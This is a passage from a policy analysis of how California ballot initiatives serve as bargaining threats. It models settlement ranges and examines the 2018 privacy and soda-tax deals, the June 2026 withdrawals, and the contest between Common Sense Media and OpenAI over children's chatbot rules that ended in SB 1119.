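Signature requirements may be a poor measure of cost. Heim and Marxer found no correlation between a state's requirement and how often its citizens put measures on the ballot. A requirement of 5 percent of the vote means more than half a million signatures in California and a small fraction of that in South Dakota, so the same rule can cost very different amounts to meet. A wealthy company can pay for either petition drive, while a group of volunteers may manage only the smaller one. None of the indexes accounts for who the likely proponents are or how much money they have.

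After successful campaigns to legalize marijuana, raise the minimum wage, expand Medicaid and protect abortion rights, some state legislators have advanced laws that make initiatives harder to use (Matsusaka 2025). Legislators have the most reason to do this where initiatives have been effective, so the states with the hardest rules might include some where the threat of an initiative has worked best. In that case, a comparison between states would hide how much hard rules weaken the threat.

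Most of these studies also do not account for whether a petition goes first to the legislature (an indirect initiative) or straight to the ballot (a direct one). Hug's model predicts that this matters, but he offered only tentative evidence for it. When he wrote, nineteen states had a direct initiative and nine had an indirect one. Some had both, which leaves few states for a clean comparison.

### What carries over to AI rules

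Researchers would learn little about AI rules from a statistical test of this kind yet. Of the 24 states with the initiative, Mississippi can't use it, and Illinois limits it to matters concerning the legislature. That leaves 22 states where voters could initiate an AI rule and 28 where they couldn't. If researchers compared the two groups on a single yes-or-no rule, such as whether operators must check users' ages, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 14 points, so they couldn't reliably detect an effect of 9 points. To detect one, they would need about 20 separate AI rules, with reliable polls on each in every state, and more if a state that passes one rule tends to pass the others.

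Without such a test, Matsusaka's estimate gives a rough idea of scale. Where the initiative wasn't available, laws matched majority opinion about 47 percent of the time, and the threat added 9 points. If the same were true of AI, the threat would change the outcome in about one case in eleven. That average includes many issues on which nobody was preparing a measure, so a threat from a proponent with money and a finished text should have a larger effect. A petition that its proponents let lapse, as both of California's child-safety proponents did, might have a smaller effect.

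Congruence studies could also understate the effect on AI rules because they count only whether a state has a law. Suppose a legislature that would have passed a law at 3 on the strictness scale passes one at 6 to head off an initiative. A study that records only whether the state regulates chatbots would find no effect. California regulated companion chatbots in 2025 with SB 243 and again in 2026 with SB 1119, but the second law would not change how such a study classifies the state. Matsusaka acknowledges this simplification in his own work, which treats all states that allow the death penalty the same, whichever crimes it covers.

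Leemann and Wasserfallen's findings suggest that the effect of a possible popular vote on AI rules depends on how far apart politicians and voters are and on whether politicians can tell how far apart they are. The polls show one-sided opinion on whether to regulate AI more, and the initiative had its biggest advantage in Matsusaka's data when opinion was similarly one-sided. But the polls are only a weak signal of what voters want in particular provisions. The threat of a vote is therefore more likely to get a state to pass some law on chatbots than to determine what that law contains.

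Leemann and Wasserfallen also expect direct democracy to matter most on issues that cut across the usual division between left and right, because elections already pull politicians toward voters on the issues that parties fight over. They regard their evidence for this as only suggestive. They thought the effect would be limited in the United States, since most American issues follow party lines. AI may be an exception, because the Navigator poll found majorities in both parties for more regulation. A voter who cares about chatbots can't easily express that by choosing a party, so an initiative would give legislators information that an ordinary election does not.

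The cantons are a poor guide to a fight with a rich industry. Leemann and Wasserfallen note that well-organized and heavily funded interest groups hardly exist there, unlike in California. Matsusaka's nine issues also differ from AI, because no industry loses much revenue when a state requires parental consent for an abortion or makes English its official language. He warned against generalizing from them to subjects such as taxes and spending, and AI rules resemble his issues even less. AI rules are new and change quickly, and the companies they affect can afford to file initiatives of their own.

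## Trading a law for the withdrawal of a measure

Legislators who suspect that a group may file an initiative can, without negotiating with anyone, pass a law that makes filing pointless, as California's legislature may have done with its environmental review law in 1993. They can also strike an open bargain, in which a named proponent withdraws a filed measure in exchange for the passage of a particular bill. Comparisons between states count both as indirect effects, but an open bargain is much easier to prove because it leaves a petition, a signed notice of withdrawal and sometimes a bill that mentions the measure it replaces.

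Ballotpedia's *List of California ballot initiatives that were withdrawn after signature verification* gives a reason for each of the state's 14 withdrawals between 2016 and 2024. In ten cases the legislature passed a compromise bill. In another it put a compromise amendment on the ballot, and in one it agreed to withdraw a bill that the proponents opposed. The list doesn't show how often a threat works, because it leaves out proponents who bargained, got nothing and went to a vote.

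In Gerber's model, open bargains never happen because legislators know in advance which petitions will succeed. In practice, legislators often wait to see whether a proponent can collect enough signatures, then negotiate over a measure that is close to qualifying for the ballot.

### The bargaining range

Suppose the law in force stands at 3 on the strictness scale, and a safety group has a measure at 9 with enough signatures. Everyone thinks it has a 60 percent chance of winning. The vote then yields a law of 9 with probability 0.6 and leaves 3 otherwise, which averages

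0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6

A campaign would cost each side 1 point. The proponent values a vote the same as a law at 5.6 (6.6 minus the cost), so it prefers any stricter law to a vote. The opponents, who want looser rules, value a vote the same as a law at 7.6, so they prefer any looser law to a vote. Both sides therefore prefer any law between 5.6 and 7.6 to a vote. This bargaining range exists because a deal saves the two sides 2 points of campaign costs. If they share the saving equally, the law ends up at 6.6.

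| Cost to the proponent | Cost to the opponents | Laws both sides prefer to a vote | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.6 to 7.6 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.6 to 7.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.6 to 9.6 | 7.6 |

The side facing the more expensive campaign gets the worse deal, by half the difference in costs. (In the last row, opponents would accept a law even stricter than the measure. That makes sense only if they can't escape the cost by staying out of the campaign, perhaps because much of it is bad publicity.)

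Money already spent on signatures doesn't affect the bargain, so proponents have a reason to collect signatures before they negotiate. Suppose the signatures cost 2 points and the campaign costs 1, and the petition is sure to succeed. A proponent who negotiates before collecting signatures still has 3 points to pay, so an equal split gives it a law at 5.6. A proponent who negotiates afterward has only 1 point left to pay and gets a law at 6.6. Legislators who wait for the signatures end up with a stricter law, but they avoid conceding anything to proponents who would never have reached the ballot.

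The split need not be equal. If the legislature can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can propose slightly more than 5.6, and the proponent should still accept. The legislature in Gerber's model has this advantage because it moves first and concedes only enough to make a petition not worth its cost. In open bargaining, the proponent can also make a final offer and might get close to 7.6.

The two sides may also disagree about the measure's chance of passing, in which case at least one of them has misjudged it. If the proponent puts the chance at 80 percent, it will refuse any law below 6.8. If the opponents put it at 40 percent, they will refuse any law above 6.4. No law satisfies both, so the measure goes to a vote.

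### A privacy law in one week

In 2018, Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco real estate developer, was the main backer of an initiative that would have given Californians new rights over the data companies hold about them. His campaign submitted nearly 630,000 signatures in May (Californians for Consumer Privacy, *California Consumer Privacy Act Qualifies For November Ballot*) and needed 365,880. On June 25 the state declared the measure eligible for the ballot (California Secretary of State, *New Measure Eligible for California's November 2018 Ballot*, 2018). The deadline to withdraw it was three days later.

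A privacy bill, AB 375, had been before the legislature since 2017. In the week before the deadline, legislators rewrote it to address the same issues as the initiative, and Mactaggart announced that he would withdraw if the new version passed unchanged and the governor signed it in time. A senate committee approved it 5 to 0 on June 26. Two days later the senate passed it 36 to 0 and the assembly 73 to 0, and it became law the same day (LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018)). According to the official digest reproduced by Plural Policy (2018), the law would operate only if Mactaggart withdrew the initiative, so nobody had to rely on his promise.

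The bill was stricter than the initiative in some ways and looser in others. The table compares the initiative's official summary with two accounts of the bill: Sumagaysay's *Privacy In California* (2018) and *California consumer privacy bill fast tracked to replace November ballot initiative*, by the lawyers Brennan, Woo and Hall.

| | Initiative | AB 375 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what a company holds | Categories of information | The information itself |
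| Stopping the sale of data | On request | On request, and companies need consent before selling data about anyone under 16 |
| Deleting data | No provision | On request |
| Enforcement | Consumers, whistleblowers and public agencies | The attorney general, with private lawsuits only over security breaches |

Mactaggart mainly gave up enforcement by private lawsuit, which is often what companies fear most. *The Unlikely Activists Who Took On Silicon Valley—and Won*, a *New York Times* article by Nicholas Confessore excerpted by e-flux, reports that he thought the core of his measure had survived and was in some ways stronger. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog said the bill might not be as strong as the initiative, but that the initiative had provided the leverage. An insurance agents' association called the bill a "lighter version" and said many people expected the initiative to pass (IIABCal,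 *Legislative Update*, 2018). If that expectation was right, the bargaining range lay close to the measure, and a deal would be likely to keep most of it.

By then, Google, Comcast, Verizon, AT&T and Facebook had each given $200,000 to fight the measure, and Facebook and Verizon had since dropped their opposition. By settling, the companies avoided the far larger cost of a statewide campaign.

The evidence that the threat produced this law is much stronger than the evidence that it produced California's 2026 chatbot law. The bill had been in the legislature for a year, became law within a week of being rewritten, and would take effect only if the initiative was withdrawn. At the committee hearing, Senator Henry Stern said, "This initiative put us in a spot," and Mactaggart told Sumagaysay he was certain there would have been no conversation on privacy without the initiative. Mactaggart had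 an interest in believing this, but Stern was uneasy about the bill and had no reason to flatter him.

Legislators probably had many reservations about the bill despite the unanimous votes. Senators acknowledged that it would need changes, according to KPBS's *California Lawmakers Advance Last-Minute Data Privacy Bill* (2018). Legislators can change their own bills far more easily than a law that voters have approved. Mactaggart went back to voters in 2020 with another privacy measure, Proposition 24.

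### Soda taxes for local taxes

On the day the privacy bill passed, Governor Jerry Brown signed AB 1838, which barred California's cities and counties from imposing new taxes on soda until 2031. In return, the beverage industry withdrew an initiative that would have required a two-thirds vote of residents for every local tax, not only those on soda. Many local taxes needed only a simple majority, and the state's Legislative Analyst found that about half of those approved since 2012 would have failed under the higher requirement. The initiative would also have made it harder for the state to raise certain fees.

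The industry wanted protection from local soda taxes. Berkeley had adopted one in 2014, and Albany, Oakland and San Francisco had followed. One study found that sales of sugary drinks in Berkeley fell 9.6 percent in a year, according to KFF Health News' *Under Pressure, California Lawmakers Ban Soda Taxes For 12 Years* (2018). The deal left those four taxes in place but blocked a tax of 1.5 cents an ounce that Santa Cruz officials had voted that same week to put on the November ballot.

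According to Ballotpedia's *California Two-Thirds Vote for State and Local Revenue Increases Initiative (2018)*, Robert Lapsley filed the measure in November 2017. The campaign needed 585,407 signatures, and the measure became eligible for the ballot on June 27, 2018, one day before the deadline. Supporters had raised $8.3 million and spent $3.3 million. Of the money raised, $7 million came from the beverage association's political committee, whose largest donors were Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. Opponents, mainly public employee unions and the League of California Cities, had raised $525,000 and spent none of it.

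Legislators published the bill on the evening of Saturday, June 23. Brown signed it the following Thursday, and Lapsley formally withdrew the initiative minutes later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California bans local soda taxes* (2018). Brown wrote that soda taxes combat the harm sugar does to children, but he called part of the initiative "an abomination" and said mayors across the state had asked him to support the deal.

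The privacy bill falls on a line between the old law and the initiative, but the soda tax ban doesn't, because legislators and the beverage companies traded one subject for another. Suppose the local-tax measure has only a 30 percent chance of passing, and that passage would leave legislators 20 points worse off and the companies 8 points better off. A vote then means an average loss of 6 points for legislators and an average gain of 2.4 for the companies. If a ban on soda taxes would leave legislators 3 points worse off and the companies 7 points better off, both sides gain by trading, even without counting campaign costs.

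This calculation doesn't include voters' opinion of soda taxes. In the one-issue model, a threat can move the law only toward the median voter, because voters would reject a measure that moved it away. That limit doesn't apply when the measure and the law concern different subjects. The threat to local taxes had to be believable, but the soda tax ban could have been quite unpopular. Voters may also have liked it, but they never voted on it statewide.

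The beverage industry's allies also lost out. In *Withdrawal of the Taxpayer Protection Act Could Haunt the American Beverage Association*, the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association complained that a broad coalition had backed and helped draft the measure, only for its main donor to trade it for a ban on soda taxes. Under the rule in Justia, once a petition is on file, a majority of its official proponents can withdraw it without the consent of other supporters or the people who signed.

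### Sacramento in June 2026

In the weeks before the June 25, 2026, deadline, proponents of eight initiatives bargained with each other or with the state's leaders, or prepared for a vote in case the talks failed. Ballotpedia (2026) counted five withdrawals that month, bringing the total since 2014 to 19. The table lists the main negotiations.

| Measures | What the proponents got | Result |
|---|---|---|
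| Uber's limits on car accident claims, and a rival measure by trial lawyers on the safety of ride-hailing | SB 623, a law with parts of both | Both withdrawn |
| A health union's cap on hospital executives' pay, and the hospitals' measure on the political spending of health unions | An agreement between the union and the hospitals | Both withdrawn |
| A two-thirds vote for local special taxes proposed by citizens | A milder amendment that the legislature put on the ballot | Withdrawn |
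| A one-time 5 percent tax on billionaires' wealth | Nothing | Went to voters and lost |

Uber's measure would have guaranteed accident victims at least 75 percent of any damages they won, in effect capping their lawyers' fees at a quarter. It would also have limited what victims could recover for medical costs. The Consumer Attorneys of California, the trial lawyers' association, answered with an initiative to increase Uber's liability for sexual misconduct and require fingerprint checks of drivers. Uber had set aside $78 million and the lawyers had raised about $77 million, according to CalMatters (2026). The two sides announced a deal on June 18, a day after the state said both measures had enough signatures.

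Each side gave up the provision that most threatened the other. SB 623 has no limit on lawyers' fees, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *S.B. No. 623 Umberg & Papan. Automobile accidents* (2026) mentions no fingerprint checks or new liability for sexual misconduct. Uber got a limit on the medical costs that victims can recover in ride-hailing cases when a doctor treats them in exchange for a share of the eventual damages. The limit is generally the 70th percentile of local charges for the same treatment. The lawyers got annual background checks and a longer list of crimes that disqualify drivers. The assembly passed the bill 75 to 0 on June 25 (LegiScan, *CA SB623*, 2026), and it became law the same day.

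Much of the cost of the bargain may fall on people who did not make it. The limit on medical bills reduces the income of doctors who treat accident victims on credit and of investors who buy those debts. A group of medical providers that had spent money against Uber's measure did not answer CalMatters' questions about the deal. Consumer Watchdog, which had also opposed the measure, said the bill "strikes a fair balance."

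The local-tax negotiations revived the issue that the beverage industry had traded away in 2018. This time the Howard Jarvis Taxpayers Association and the California Business Roundtable sponsored the initiative themselves. They wanted a two-thirds requirement that would also cancel some existing taxes. The legislature agreed to put an amendment before voters that applied the requirement only to future taxes, and it removed one of its own older amendments, which the taxpayer groups opposed, from the ballot. Legislators can't amend the constitution without a popular vote, so they could offer to put the requirement on the ballot but not to enact it themselves.

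### Why the billionaire tax talks failed

Service Employees International Union-United Healthcare Workers West proposed a ballot measure for a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of billionaires in California. The union expected it to raise $100 billion, mainly to replace federal money that Congress had cut from health care. On June 18, the day after the state announced the measure had enough signatures, the union offered to drop it if Governor Newsom would support a 2 percent tax passed by the legislature. Newsom refused within hours, according to the Associated Press' *California labor union offers to scale back billionaire tax proposal after pushback* (2026). His office said a lower rate did not fix the proposal's "fundamental flaws".

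Newsom thought a tax in one state would drive rich people away and reduce income tax revenue, nearly half of which comes from the top 1 percent of earners. If so, even a 2 percent tax could do harm, so a lower rate was not much of a concession. Legislative leaders had also just passed a budget that raised money in other ways. Even with Newsom's support, a tax increase needs two-thirds of each house, while the initiative needed only a simple majority of voters. The union knew how to bargain, since it settled with the hospitals that same week.

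The size of the tax made a bargain harder still. The union estimated that each percentage point of the tax was worth $20 billion. Hwang (2026) reported in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* that opponents eventually spent $378 million, more than 10 times what supporters spent. The two campaigns together cost about as much as 0.02 points of the tax would raise. If both sides had put the measure's chance of passing at 40 percent, the only rates they both preferred to a vote would have been within about 0.02 points of 2 percent. If the union had put the chance even one percentage point higher than opponents did, no rate would have suited both sides. Billionaires were also not part of the talks between Newsom and the union, though several were paying for rival initiatives.

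The union's offer suggests that it doubted it would win or feared the courts would strike down the tax. It went ahead with the measure on June 25, and its president, Dave Regan, said he was "all in" (Associated Press' *California voters will consider a measure in November to raise taxes* (2026)). Voters rejected the tax by 52.8 to 47.2 percent.

The rival initiatives made losing worse for the union. One of them, Proposition 42, would ban future wealth taxes, and it was ahead by 51.6 to 48.4 percent on November 9. Its passage could block the union's plan to try again in 2028 and leave the union worse off than if it had never filed. In the strictness example, if a rival measure would lower the law's strictness from 3 to 1 whenever the safety group's measure failed, the average result of a vote would fall from 6.6 to 5.8, and the bargaining range would move down to between 4.8 and 6.8. Opponents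 who can afford a rival initiative can therefore get a better deal as well as a better chance of winning in November.

### What the deadline does

Bargaining in California ends at 5 p.m. on the day the Secretary of State certifies the ballot. After that, the proponent and the governor can no longer remove the measure by agreement. Legislators would gain nothing from a deal made in July, so each side has a reason to hold out until late June, hoping the other will give in.

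The real deadline for a bill is about three days earlier, because the text must be public for 72 hours before legislators can act on it (Manatt's *CA Legislative Compromise to Sweeping Data Privacy Ballot Initiative Takes Major Step* (2018)). For the 2026 deadline, that meant publishing by the afternoon of June 22. Committees could still hold hearings after that, but they had little room to change the bill, since any amendment would restart the 72 hours. The senate committee scheduled its hearing on SB 623 for June 23. It said it knew of no opposition but warned that opponents might not have had time to come forward.

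This haste gives the parties to a deal an advantage over everyone else. Legislators must accept or reject the whole text, and voting no means risking the initiative. In 2018 the soda tax ban went from publication to law in five days, and the activists it affected were "stunned", according to the Los Angeles Times. The deadline may also lead to badly drafted laws, as senators feared with AB 375.

The deadline also falls before the two sides have the best information. They often disagree about the odds in June, when few voters have heard of the measure. By October, after several months of polls, they may agree about who is likely to win. Both might then prefer a deal, which would still save money, but the measure is already on the ballot. The opponents of the billionaire tax had raised about $118 million by the deadline, and most of the $378 million came later.

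A later deadline can lead sponsors to withdraw a measure in exchange for a promise instead of a law. On August 27, 2026, the road builders behind a Colorado amendment to protect road funding announced that they would withdraw it, less than ten weeks before the vote, as Slevin (2026) reported in *Colorado road funding ballot measure will be pulled following deal*. They had negotiated with two legislators and Phil Weiser, the state attorney general and Democratic candidate for governor, and received a "strong commitment" to a "funding framework" whose details they didn't publish. That promise depended partly on an election. Mactaggart and the beverage industry took less risk in 2018 because each could wait for a signed law before withdrawing.

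### The price of a seat at the table

Critics say these bargains reward whoever can afford a petition. During the soda tax debate, Assemblyman Jim Wood called the industry's tactics "extortion", and Carter Headrick of the American Heart Association called them "blackmail". Senator Scott Wiener compared the initiative to a nuclear weapon aimed at the government, though he thought his colleagues were reasonable to give in. According to CalMatters, interest groups pay for initiatives every election cycle and use them as leverage in the June negotiations.

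Campaign finance figures support the critics. The campaigns whose measures left California's 2024 ballot before the vote had raised $180.5 million by the end of March, including $71.7 million from restaurants fighting a minimum wage law (Ballotpedia, 2024). The beverage industry's campaign had spent $3.3 million when it won a ban lasting more than twelve years, or less than $300,000 for each year of the ban. Public health groups that wanted soda taxes had no petition of their own to trade, so legislators could refuse them without facing a ballot measure.

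But money alone didn't win concessions. The health union could afford about 875,000 signatures and still got nothing from Newsom. Mactaggart was rich, but the companies opposing him were far richer, and the law he obtained gave rights to consumers who had paid nothing. His threat worked because many people expected his measure to pass. A poor group with an equally popular idea would have had the same chance of winning a vote, but it could not have afforded the signatures needed to get on the ballot.

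Defenders of withdrawal argue that legislators write better laws than campaigns do, and that a deal spares both sides an expensive fight. This is a good argument when the bill covers the same subject as the initiative, as AB 375 did, because legislators can fix mistakes in the text and still give voters much of what they would have approved. The argument is much weaker for a trade like the soda tax ban, which gave the initiative's supporters nothing they had signed for.

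Some legislators objected on those supporters' behalf. Republican senator Jeff Stone said the deal sent a million petition signers the message "that their voices don't matter". Senator Joel Anderson had voted against the 2014 law that allows late withdrawals and had warned that it would restrict Californians' ability to put initiatives before their fellow voters. As the measure's proponent, Lapsley could take it off the ballot with one signed notice.

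## Children's chatbots in California, 2025 and 2026

California's contest over children's chatbots left far fewer records than the privacy law of 2018 or the deals of June 2026, because the initiatives' sponsors never submitted any signatures. The other cases left clear records of verified signatures, formal withdrawals and replacement bills. For the chatbot initiatives, the best evidence of what they achieved is the wording of five texts, two from the legislature and three from the sponsors, that appeared within about a year.

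### A veto and two petitions

AB 1064, introduced by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and sponsored by Common Sense Media, would have kept children away from companion chatbots that posed risks such as encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit exchanges. In September 2025 the state senate removed several provisions that had drawn opposition, according to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025). Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies still opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Newsom vetoed it on October 13. He argued that such broad restrictions might end up barring minors from these products entirely. Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

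The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults. Bauer-Kahan attacked the timing in a statement from her office, *OpenAI Announces “Erotica” for ChatGPT Days After Lobbying Against Child Safety Legislation* (2025). Because the feature was for adults only, it didn't contradict anything OpenAI had said about children, but it made children's protection depend on how well the company could identify them.

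James Steyer of Common Sense Media filed the California Kids AI Safety Act on October 22. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2025), it kept AB 1064's ban and would also have barred companies from offering children AI products that collect their biometric data, such as fingerprints, or that assess their emotions outside a limited medical context. The state Department of Justice would have sorted children's AI products into four levels of risk, certified independent auditors and published summaries of their reports. Schools would have had to ban phones and other internet devices during school time by July 2027.

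The initiative also let harmed children sue for three times their actual damages or $5,000 per violation, whichever was greater, with the second amount capped at $1 million per child. A company whose violations did slight but real harm to 10,000 children would have owed at least $50 million. The same formula applied to social media companies that failed to take proper steps to avoid injuring children.

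On December 5 the lawyer Thomas Hiltachk filed a rival initiative for OpenAI. *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (Hiltachk 2025) essentially repeated SB 243, the chatbot law that Newsom had signed in October, including its private right of action. Hiltachk wrote that "opponents of AI" had sought to block that law, although Common Sense Media's initiative would have added to it. CalMatters reported that critics called the filing manipulative and said OpenAI meant it to thwart stronger protections.

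OpenAI's measure would have left the rules for chatbots as they were but made it harder for legislators to tighten them. The legislature can amend SB 243 by a simple majority. If voters had approved the same rules through that measure, changing them would have taken two-thirds of each house and the governor's signature, and the change would have had to further the measure's purposes. Common Sense Media's initiative let the legislature amend it by a simple majority, as Ballotpedia noted.

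### How one measure can cancel another

Each initiative contained a clause under which only the one with more yes votes would take effect if voters approved both. California's constitution already has a milder rule for measures approved at the same election, under which the one with more yes votes prevails only where they conflict. OpenAI's clause went further by declaring any other measure on the same subject, including the California Kids AI Safety Act by name, to be in conflict and entirely void if it got fewer votes. If the safety act had passed with fewer votes, even its ban on phones in schools, which has nothing to do with chatbots, would have been lost.

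Such a clause favors the milder measure, because fewer people object to it. Suppose voters fall into three groups and judge each measure separately:

| Voters | Share | Strict measure | Mild measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want strict rules | 55% | Yes | Yes |
| Want mild rules only | 25% | No | Yes |
| Want neither | 20% | No | No |
| Total voting yes | | 55% | 80% |

Both measures pass, the mild one takes effect, and the strict one is void even though 55 percent of voters wanted it. To prevent this, supporters of the strict measure making up more than 25 of those 55 percentage points would have to vote no on the mild one. Voting no is usually risky, because if the strict measure failed, they would have helped to defeat their second choice too. Here the risk was almost zero because OpenAI's measure repeated rules that would stay in force anyway. But voters would have had to know that, and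 telling them would probably have taken an expensive campaign. Anyone who read only a short summary would have seen two measures to protect children from chatbots and might well have voted for both.

A rival like this also weakens the original proponent's position in negotiations. If the strict measure has a 60 percent chance of passing, and the rival would get more votes in a third of the cases where it does, the strict measure's chance of becoming law falls to 40 percent. Its proponent should therefore settle for less. OpenAI had to spend only $2,000 and some legal fees to create this threat, although getting its measure on the ballot would have required more than half a million signatures.

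### The merger

On January 9, 2026, the two sides announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text. Its own initiative could no longer be amended, and the state had cleared it for signature gathering on December 26, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proposed Initiative Enters Circulation* (2025). OpenAI's filing could still be amended, but only for about 35 days from December 5. The merged text, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), went to the attorney general as an amendment to that filing on day 34. If the talks had run a few days longer, the sponsors would have had to file a new measure and wait for another title, leaving almost no time to collect signatures for November.

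Common Sense Media gave up its proposed ban on risky chatbots, rules on phones in schools and large damages for harmed children. OpenAI accepted age estimation, yearly independent audits, parental controls and a ban on advertising targeted at children, none of which had been in its own measure. OpenAI also pledged $10 million to the committee formed to promote the joint measure and was its only funder as of April, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. At 2024 prices, paying for the signatures would have left less than $2 million of that for the campaign, but a measure that OpenAI supported would have needed a much smaller campaign than one it opposed.

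Both sponsors had other reasons to agree. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told KQED that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered for the company's "societal license" to operate. At the time, OpenAI faced several lawsuits over suicides and delusions that the plaintiffs linked to ChatGPT. Steyer said his group's polling showed overwhelming support in both parties for stronger protections. Such support was a reason to go to the voters alone, but it did not guarantee that his measure would beat OpenAI's.

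CalMatters and KQED both described the merged measure as an amendment to the state constitution, and Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, objected to it partly for that reason, warning that it would be unnecessarily hard to revise. The measure was actually a proposed statute, as the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) confirms, so it needed about 328,000 fewer signatures than CalMatters reported. Padilla was still partly right, because the merged text kept OpenAI's two-thirds rule for amendments.

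### What critics found in the measure

Many groups that had wanted stricter rules opposed the compromise. In a February letter to the chairs of the legislature's policy committees, Common Cause (2026) and other organizations argued that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing California consumer protections. Two groups that campaign for technology regulation said it would shield companies from accountability, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, complained that the protections were too narrow, that families would find it harder to sue, and that the companies responsible for the harm would write their own rules.

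The measure's text supports much of this. It defined "severe harm" as significant physical injury from suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. A company's yearly risk assessment had to cover only risks of severe harm, so it could leave out a child's growing emotional dependence on a chatbot. Common Sense Media's announcement said the measure would stop AI systems from simulating romantic relationships with children. The text banned this only if the exchange included sexually explicit content, instructed the child to engage in sexual conduct, or materially interfered with real relationships.

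The critics were partly right about lawsuits. Only the attorney general could have enforced the measure's new duties, so a family could not have sued a company for skipping its age checks or risk assessment. The measure would still have let people sue over breaches of SB 243's existing duties. It also said that the attorney general's enforcement power did not stop an individual child from seeking damages under other state laws. But that sentence protected only individual suits, and companies would probably have argued that it ruled out class actions. Class actions matter because a lawyer may turn down a case over a small harm to one child but might take one on behalf of thousands.

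Common Sense Media defended the deal as the strongest measure of its kind in the country, and Steyer said he did not want to confuse voters with competing measures. The deal may have been stronger than other states' measures, but the critics were comparing it with the much stricter initiative his group had filed in October.

The state cleared the merged measure for signature gathering on February 10, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. The sponsors shelved it that month without formally withdrawing it. In March, EPIC and other groups were still calling on OpenAI to "fully withdraw" it. They had some reason to, because a petition completed by August could still have put the measure on the 2028 ballot.

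### Adam's Law

Padilla wrote SB 1119 with Bauer-Kahan and Assemblymember Buffy Wicks. He introduced it on February 17 and amended it on March 25, according to its legislative history. Steyer endorsed the legislators' bills the next day in Common Sense Media's *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids* (2026). The legislators later called SB 1119 Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life in 2025. His parents are suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT coached him.

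The first reactions came from both industry and children's advocates. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies opposed the bill unless it was amended, but called it an important step in the right direction. They preferred the legislature, where "all stakeholders can have a seat at the table", to the ballot initiatives. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 2023*, a startup group argued that a companion bill would cost small companies too much, while the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego said it did not go far enough.

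OpenAI took part in the negotiations that followed. In *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*, Forlini (2026) quoted a source who described moments of "intense negotiation" but could not say which points caused them. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved". OpenAI may have had an interest in spreading the responsibility, but each of the other companies had products or policies that the bill would affect.

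OpenAI appears to have wanted the bill to allow some chatbot memory. In an August 28 letter to Newsom, its policy chief, Ann O'Leary, praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory" and argued that a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations can recognize worrying patterns (OpenAI, 2026). The final text of SB 1119 turns memory off by default for children but makes exceptions for those aged 16 and 17. Companies may let these teenagers resume stored conversations if the companies don't use the conversations to build a lasting profile, and may offer them full memory by default if they have effective safeguards. The senate gave final approval on August 31, and Newsom signed the bill ten days later.

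Forlini also reported that Anthropic, which doesn't allow users under 18, had negotiated its way out of complying with the bill. The law's exemption is narrower than that suggests, and it covers any company that bars minors. Such a company escapes the duties on default settings, harmful outputs, advertising and audits, but it must still check users' ages, publish a description of how it does so, and answer to prosecutors if it fails. The exemption follows from the law's approach, since a company with no child users has no child settings to adjust. But a minor who gets past the age check would probably have no claim under SB 1119, because the duties a child can sue over apply only to companies that allow minors.

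### The five texts compared

| | AB 1064 | Common Sense Media's initiative | OpenAI's initiative | Merged measure | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products barred to minors | Companion chatbots foreseeably capable of listed harms | Similar, plus products that collect biometrics or read emotions | None | None | None |
| Age checks | Needed to apply the ban | Needed to apply the ban | None | Age estimation, or a signal from the device or app store | Mainly a signal from the device or app store, or child protections for every user |
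| Independent audits | None | Yes, by state-certified auditors | None | Every year | Every two years, the first by 2029 |
| Public enforcement | Attorney general | Department of Justice, $25,000 per violation | None specified | Attorney general, up to $1,000 per violation or $10,000 if willful | Public prosecutors, up to $5,000 per child or $15,000 if intentional |
| Private right of action | Harmed children | Harmed children, with triple or minimum damages | Anyone injured, at least $1,000 per violation | Only for SB 243's existing duties | Harmed children, for some duties, with no minimum |
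| Votes needed to amend | Majority | Majority | Two-thirds, and only to further its purposes | Two-thirds, and only to further its purposes | Majority |

The ban that led to Newsom's veto appears only in the first two texts. The merged measure and SB 1119 both let children use chatbots but regulate what the chatbots do.

SB 1119 is stricter than the merged measure on the rules a family would notice. The merged measure would have given parents tools to set time limits. SB 1119 sets default limits for children of one hour per session and two hours a day across a company's chatbots, and only a parent can change them. It also bars chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering a child excessively or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support. The law's definition of harm includes severe psychological harm, some financial harm and serious invasions of privacy.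 Companies may not sell what they learn about a child through a chatbot, while the merged measure would have allowed such sales with a parent's consent.

The merged measure was stricter on audits than SB 1119 and covered more products. It would have required companies to have an audit every year and send the full report to the attorney general, although it set no deadline for the rules that had to come before the audits. Under SB 1119, the attorney general normally gets a summary and can ask for the full report only for cause, and companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue need no audit until 2032. The merged measure would also have applied to most consumer chatbots. SB 1119 applies only to companion chatbots, so a company could argue that its product is exempt because it doesn't meet a user's social needs. That argument might be hard to make for a general chatbot that many teenagers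 talk to about their feelings.

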